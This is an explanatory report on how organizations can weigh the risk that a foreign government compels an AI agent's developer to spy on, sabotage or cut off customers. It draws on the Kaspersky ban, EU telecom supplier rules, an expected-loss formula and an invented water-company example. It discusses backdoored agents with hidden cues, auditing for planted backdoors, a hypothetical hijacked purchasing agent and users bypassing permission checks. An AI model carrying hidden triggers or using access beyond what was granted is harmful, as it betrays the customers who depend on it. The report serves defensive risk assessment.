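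The developer loses a good deal of control when the customer hosts the agent. It has to choose the targets and the cue for any hidden behaviour before release, cannot respond to later events, and may never learn whether the behaviour worked. The customer's copy also stays the same until the customer replaces it, so earlier test results continue to apply. A self-hosted agent still needs narrow permissions and human review.

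### Why antivirus software is harder to confine

Most of these measures would stop antivirus software from doing its job. Malware can be in any file, so it could go undetected in a folder that the software may not read. The software has to stop a malicious program before it starts, which leaves no time to ask a person. Delaying signatures by a week exposes the customer to a week of new malware.

Many agents have a task with clear boundaries. An agent that prepares invoices needs only the invoices and a price list. It works just as well with last month's version of the client software, and it can wait ten minutes for someone to approve a payment. Its owner can restrict its access, delay its updates and require approval for payments without the developer's help, whereas the safeguards that Commerce rejected depended largely on Kaspersky or its reviewers.

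Some agents are closer to antivirus software in that they need broad access to work well. Krebs on Security notes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, so that it can manage their inbox and calendar, run programs and browse the web. An agent that watches a company's network for intruders would also need to see almost everything and react quickly. Strict limits would remove much of the reason for having such an agent, so customers have to trust its developer nearly as much as they would an antivirus company.

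### Whether useful agents accumulate access

These limits may still erode over time. Each time an agent stops for lack of permission, somebody has a reason to grant it more, and few people have any incentive to remove permissions later. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that receives broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". The organization reviews these permissions only at the start, and other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's results. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and can approve payments, while the logs look legitimate.

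Figures from real use support the sceptic. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules letting some commands run without a prompt, and this share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules covered whole programming languages such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. An earlier Anthropic study, described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted the agent more often, so they had not stopped paying attention.

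These numbers measure how often people remove prompts, not how many systems their agents can reach. Some of the sessions without checks may have run on isolated machines, where skipping the prompts is reasonable. The figures are good evidence that limits fail when each user can relax them for convenience, but much weaker evidence about limits that an administrator sets on the company's own servers.

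Anthropic's remedy is to let its classifier make the decisions. It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Auto mode sets aside users' broadest rules and, according to Anthropic's evidence, stops far more dangerous commands than tired people do. It also moves the checking from the customer to the developer, which doesn't help if a state compels the developer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

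Commercial pressure makes the sceptic's prediction more likely to come true. The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but companies already go well beyond this advice. Anthropic says that at businesses that have adopted auto mode, programmers who use it complete about 25 percent more code changes. The figure may partly reflect which programmers choose to use it, but a manager who sees it will find it hard to insist on more prompts.

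Setting an agent's access to expire is safer than relying on someone to remember to remove it. If its access to the accounts system expires every 30 days, the agent loses that access unless someone decides to renew it. The agencies also recommend using separate agents for separate functions and regularly auditing for permissions that have drifted.

Dividing access among separate agents offers less protection when one company hosts them all. If ten agents each read one department's files, their shared host can see the files of all ten departments, even if each agent has only the permissions it needs. To assess what a compelled developer could do, an organization has to add up the access of all the agents that depend on that developer.

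## How an organization can weigh the risks before granting access

An organization that has added up an agent's access knows how much harm the agent could do. It still has to judge how likely that harm is and whether the agent's usefulness justifies the risk. People who agree on the facts about a supplier often disagree on this judgment because they differ on how much suspicion is enough to reject it.

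### Three positions on foreign suppliers

The simplest rule is to exclude every supplier that a distrusted government can give orders to. Supporters can argue that exclusion works before any harm occurs, while later checks may fail. Fedasiuk writes that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors. Exclusion also keeps the organization from depending on a product it may have to remove later.

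But this rule treats very different products alike, excluding both downloaded weights on an isolated machine and an always-on agent hosted in Beijing. It is also hard to enforce. Fedasiuk, who opposes a general ban, points out that people can get DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models from dozens of sites. Many American companies don't want such a rule. Uren (2026) reports in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* that 76 technology companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models after the US Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of trade restrictions on Chinese AI laboratories.

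Some people would exclude a supplier only after seeing evidence of misuse. They can argue that exclusion is sure to have drawbacks, while anyone can raise suspicions about any foreign company. Demanding evidence makes it harder for governments to pass off protectionism as security. It also gives developers a reason to resist improper orders, because a company that expects to lose its foreign customers anyway gains little by refusing.

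Evidence that a state has misused its access may come too late or never become public. If a state saved its access for a war, there would be no misuse to find before then. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when the possible harm is small and reversible, as with an agent that drafts brochures, but it is too risky for a power company, whose first evidence of sabotage could be a blackout.

A third approach is to ask the same technical and legal questions about every supplier, wherever it comes from, which can catch a dangerous product from a friendly country. Hackers look for flaws in other companies' security products to gain the powers that Kaspersky had. The Cipher Brief cites a Google review in which 36 of the vulnerabilities newly exploited in 2023 were in business technology. Anyone replacing Kaspersky therefore also had to ask how well the new product resisted attackers.

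The same criteria can still produce different results for different countries because their laws differ. Interested parties sometimes leave out criteria that would count against them. In Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026), a Chinese trade promotion body calls for technology-neutral, performance-based rules with no country-specific provisions. Such rules would ignore legal compulsion. Officials, on the other hand, may choose criteria in order to exclude particular suppliers. Fedasiuk suggests requiring every model offered through American cloud companies to pass minimum safety tests, and expects this to exclude many Chinese models. That is fair if the test results alone decide which models stay, regardless of their country of origin.

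Common criteria are the best starting point for most organizations because they use the evidence behind the other two positions without treating either as decisive. They also take the most work, so a small organization without security staff could reasonably use a jurisdiction rule for its most sensitive systems instead.

### How Europe judges telecom suppliers

Telecom regulators faced this choice before AI buyers did, because mobile networks also depend on suppliers that keep updating them. EU governments agreed on a common approach in *Cybersecurity of 5G networks EU Toolbox of risk mitigating measures* (2020). Under it, they assess how likely a non-EU state is to interfere with each supplier, whether the supplier can keep delivering, and how good its products and security practices are. Slides from ENISA (2024), the EU's cybersecurity agency, list legal obligations and judicial constraints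 among the non-technical factors.

Under the toolbox, governments restrict high-risk suppliers in the key parts of a network, such as its core and management systems, and exclude them from those parts if necessary. Each operator should also avoid depending on one supplier or on several with similar risk profiles. The toolbox includes eleven technical measures, such as strict limits on suppliers' remote access, but concludes that technical measures alone cannot deal with interference by a foreign state.

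The US government did not believe that limiting untrusted vendors to certain parts of a network, as the European approach does, could adequately reduce the risk, according to its response in EU Reporter. The European approach suits many AI agents better, because an organization can often set a firm boundary around what an agent can reach. The American objection applies when that boundary is weak, for instance when a billing agent holds a password that also opens the control system.

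In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a stricter system for critical sectors. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it would begin by judging countries on criteria that include:

- whether law or practice makes companies report security flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them;
- whether courts and independent democratic bodies can correct the problem;
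- whether hackers controlled from the country have carried out attacks and its government has failed to cooperate in response.

Any supplier established in a designated country, or controlled by its government, companies or nationals, would count as high-risk. The nationality test is crude, because it would cover a firm in Lisbon owned by a dissident who had fled the designated country. The Commission could ban a high-risk supplier's components from key systems or choose milder measures, including separating networks, ending remote access, vetting staff and using a second supplier. It would first have to consider the economic effects and whether alternatives existed.

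A supplier could ask for an exemption, and the Commission would have to answer within nine months, which is a clearer process than Kaspersky had in the United States. But the supplier would have to "ensure the absence of any possible exercise of undue interference", which sounds as demanding as the Commerce Department's insistence on "completely effective" safeguards.

The proposal's specific criteria for countries also don't address whether a country can order its companies to withdraw a product, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June. This is a gap because the risks the proposal covers include foreign influence that disrupts a service, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026).

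By late November, EU governments had dropped the plan to designate countries and would assess individual companies instead. The governments feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to a Politico report cited in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that failing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. Huawei could still face restrictions, according to *Cybersecurity Act* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026).

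| | Toolbox of 2020 | Commission's proposal, January 2026 | EU governments' position, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom officials judge | Each supplier | Countries first, then suppliers linked to them | Each supplier |
| Where limits apply | Key parts of 5G networks | Key systems in critical sectors | Critical systems |
| Time to remove equipment from mobile networks | Each government decides | At most 36 months | More flexible |

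The governments want the deadline for removing risky suppliers to reflect the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

Most published estimates of the cost of exclusion come from interested parties. *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that 17 European telecom executives put the cost of replacing equipment at up to €40 billion. Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026) cites a study commissioned by a Dutch-Chinese business council, which estimated that Dutch businesses would lose between €290 million and €2.2 billion in the first year. That is a more than sevenfold range, so even the cost of exclusion is hard to predict.

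### A formula for expected loss

The telecom rules list what to consider but don't show how to combine it. One way is to estimate an average yearly loss for each harm that a compelled developer could cause:

*Expected yearly loss = chance of an order × chance that the developer complies × chance that nobody stops it in time × damage*

The chance that a government orders the developer to target a customer depends on what it can legally demand and how much it would gain. The chance that the developer complies depends on whether it can realistically refuse. The customer's own safeguards affect the chance of stopping the harm, and the agent's access largely determines the damage. The customer should estimate each chance assuming that the earlier steps have happened. For example, it should estimate how likely the developer is to obey this particular order once it has arrived.

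The organization then adds the results for data collection, sabotage and withdrawal. If several governments can give orders to the developer, the organization has to count the orders each might give.

The three positions differ mainly in how they treat the chance that a government will compel the developer. People who exclude suppliers by jurisdiction assume that the chance is too high whenever a distrusted government has the legal power to do so. People who wait for evidence of misuse treat it as close to zero until they see some. People who apply common criteria must estimate it for every supplier, including domestic ones.

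### An invented water company

Suppose a water company wants a foreign developer's hosted agent to maintain its software, including the programs that control its pumps. The company thinks the developer would obey nine in ten state orders, and that the company's staff would stop one in five attempts. These figures are invented.

| Harm | Yearly chance of an order | Developer complies | Nobody stops it | Damage | Expected yearly loss |
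|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 1% | 0.9 | 0.8 | $20 million | $144,000 |
| Sabotage | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.8 | $500 million | $360,000 |
| Withdrawal | 5% | 1 | 1 | $2 million | $100,000 |
| **Total** | | | | | **$604,000** |

The company assumes that the developer would comply with an order to withdraw service and that nothing could stop the withdrawal, because a host can cut off a customer within hours. An order to commit sabotage is the least likely but accounts for more than half of the total risk.

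The company could instead let the agent propose changes on a copy of the software and keep it away from the live pumps. If this cuts the damage from sabotage to $50 million, the expected loss from sabotage falls to $36,000 and the total to $280,000. Narrow access would therefore save the company an expected $324,000 a year, before subtracting the cost of the extra work. It would probably reduce data collection too, but the example doesn't count that reduction.

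The comparison should also include the agent's benefits. Suppose the agent saves the company $1.2 million a year with broad access and $800,000 with narrow access. Subtracting the expected losses leaves $596,000 for broad access and $520,000 for narrow access, so broad access is slightly better.

Then a crisis breaks out between the two countries, and the chance of a sabotage order rises tenfold, to 1 percent a year.

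| | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | $1,200,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected loss, ordinary year | $604,000 | $280,000 |
| Net result, ordinary year | $596,000 | $520,000 |
| Expected loss, crisis year | $3,844,000 | $604,000 |
| Net result, crisis year | −$2,644,000 | $196,000 |

The risks of broad access now far outweigh its benefits, though narrow access is still worthwhile. The agent's software has not changed, just as Kaspersky's had not changed when Germany warned against using it in 2022.

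Keeping broad access and tightening it when a crisis begins would work only if the company noticed the crisis early enough to reorganise its work, which might take months. If it could not react in time, narrow access would be the better permanent choice as long as the company expected a crisis year more often than about once in 38 years.

The company should do the same calculation for the alternatives. A domestic developer might be much less likely to receive a sabotage order but have weaker defences against hackers. The formula covers only harm that a state compels, so the company has to add each product's expected losses from criminals and honest mistakes before comparing the products.

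### What a clean audit is worth

An audit can reveal that a product is already compromised. A clean result should reassure the company less if such audits often miss compromised products.

Suppose 20 in every 1,000 products like this one, or 2 percent, are compromised. An audit that catches 30 percent of them finds 6 and misses 14. If it never flags a clean product, 994 products pass, including the 14 compromised ones it missed. A pass therefore only lowers the chance that a product is compromised from 2 percent to about 1.4 percent.

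Suppose 20 of 1,000 products are compromised. An audit that catches 90 percent of them finds 18 and misses 2, so about 0.2 percent of the 982 products that pass are compromised. A weaker audit would miss more, but the customer would get the same clean report for a product that passed. The customer therefore has to ask how often the auditor finds problems that really exist.

An auditor could measure how often it finds backdoors by examining products in which testers have planted them. The measured rate would probably be too optimistic, because a state's engineers may hide a backdoor better than the testers do. Still, an auditor who has never run such a test has little basis for claiming a high detection rate.

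The water company can also use the formula to help decide how much to spend on an audit. Suppose one in ten compromised products would eventually do the full sabotage damage. With narrow access, each compromised product would cost the company $5 million on average. The weaker audit has a 0.6 percent chance of preventing the purchase of a compromised product, so it is worth about $30,000, and the better audit is worth about $90,000. With broad access, both audits are worth ten times as much.

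Neither audit covers a future order. A developer with a clean product could receive its first order the day after the auditors leave, so the 0.1 percent yearly chance in the table stays the same. Continuous review of updates, however, can stop an order from taking effect. If it cut the chance that sabotage goes unstopped from 0.8 to 0.5, the expected loss from sabotage under narrow access would fall from $36,000 to $22,500.

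### Guessed probabilities and permanent damage

Nobody has good statistics on secret sabotage orders, so the 0.1 percent is a guess. A precise-looking total can hide this, and a manager who wants the agent can easily pick a lower number.

Asking which probability would change the decision is more useful. In an ordinary year, the water company gains $400,000 more from broad access than from narrow access. Broad access also increases its expected loss from sabotage, and that increase reaches $400,000 when the yearly chance of a state order is about 0.12 percent. Broad access is therefore better at 0.1 percent and narrow access is better at 0.15 percent, but no analyst could reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

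When the estimates are this close, the company should compare the costs of being wrong. Choosing narrow access unnecessarily would lose it at most $400,000 a year, while wrongly choosing broad access could lead to $500 million in damage. Other decisions depend less on the exact estimates. If narrow access cost the company only $20,000 a year in lost usefulness, narrow access would be the better choice even if the chance of an order were 0.01 percent.

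An average also doesn't distinguish a steady loss from a disaster. The company could absorb a loss of $360,000 every year, but a single loss of $500 million could bankrupt it, and no payment can undo deaths from contaminated water. The company should therefore set a limit on the worst damage it will accept from any agent, whatever the average loss, and reduce the agent's access until the worst case falls below that limit.

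Such a limit has its own danger, because people can imagine a catastrophe involving almost any product. The company should therefore be able to describe the steps that lead from the agent's access to the disaster. An agent that can change the chlorine dose clearly meets this test, but one that can only read public weather forecasts does not, unless staff or other systems act on its reports without checking them.

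Data theft can be permanent too. The company can restart a stopped pump, but it cannot take back a map of its network once a foreign intelligence service has a copy.

### Why a government may decide differently

A government has to count damage that a single company can leave out, so a risk that is acceptable to a water company's shareholders may be too high for the country. The Commerce Department counted this wider damage when it banned Kaspersky.

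A single order to the developer could also harm many customers at once. Suppose 200 water companies use the same agent with narrow access, and each has an expected sabotage loss of $36,000 a year. Each company's managers may accept that loss, but because one order could hit all 200 companies together, the government faces a yearly chance of about 0.07 percent of losing $10 billion at once. The damage could be even higher, because no company could borrow engineers or water tankers from its neighbours.

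In July 2026, a coordinated cyberattack targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Uren reports that the water stayed safe, and that the worst reported effect was that residents of one city were asked to use less water for a few hours. He does not link the attack to any supplier's product. The attack shows that attackers already try to hit many utilities at once. If those utilities shared an AI agent, a state with power over its developer could do this more easily.

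A company can reduce this danger only by choosing a different supplier from others in its sector, and it has little reason to do so if the popular one is cheaper. A government can require a mix of suppliers across the sector, as the toolbox recommends for mobile networks. The European Commission similarly argues for acting at EU level because differing national rules can leave some countries more vulnerable, with effects that spread to others.

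Governments may have secret intelligence that a company lacks, but they may also act for reasons it doesn't share, such as protecting domestic industry, punishing a rival or avoiding a trade dispute. EU governments reportedly did not name China because they feared retaliation, so a company should not take that omission as evidence that Chinese suppliers are safe. A ban is a reason to examine a supplier more closely, but the company still has to ask whether the government's reasons apply to its own use.

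### Questions to answer before granting access

An organization can save effort by asking these questions in order, because an early answer may settle the matter:

1. **What is the least access the agent needs for the task?** Assess the agent with that access and no more.
2. **What is the worst it could do with that access?** If the organization could not recover, it should narrow the task or refuse.
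3. **Who controls the hosting, updates and logs, and which governments can give those people orders?** A supplier that will not answer should not get privileged access.
4. **What can each government demand, and could the developer refuse or warn its customers?**
5. **Why would any of those governments target this organization, now or in a crisis?**
6. **Which safeguards would still work if the developer turned against the organization?** Count only those that the developer does not operate.
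7. **What have audits and tests found, in which version, and how much could they have missed?**
8. **How long could the organization work without the agent?** It should try this before it depends on the answer.
9. **How do the alternatives compare on the same questions?** Doing the work without an agent is one of them.
10. **Who else would suffer if the agent failed, and do they use the same supplier?**

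The organization should write down its estimates, the date and the name of the person responsible for reviewing them, so that someone notices when an estimate changes.

### Findings that should reverse a decision

Credible evidence of misuse is the clearest reason for an organization to suspend an agent it has approved, or at least narrow its access. The organization should do the same if it finds a hidden function that the developer cannot explain, a new owner or host under a hostile government, or a sharp rise in tension with a state that can give the developer orders. It should also reconsider if the agent has gained permissions that nobody assessed, even if the developer has done nothing wrong.

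An organization that refuses access should be open to reconsidering if it can run the weights itself, if the developer has moved control of updates beyond the reach of the government in question, or if a redesigned task needs much less access. It might also reconsider if the alternative turns out to be worse, perhaps because the replacement has serious security flaws or depends on the same host.

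An organization that refused access because a government could compel the developer should not reverse that decision because the developer offers a contract through a new company in Singapore or gets another clean test result. The same people would still control the updates, and the same government could still give them orders.
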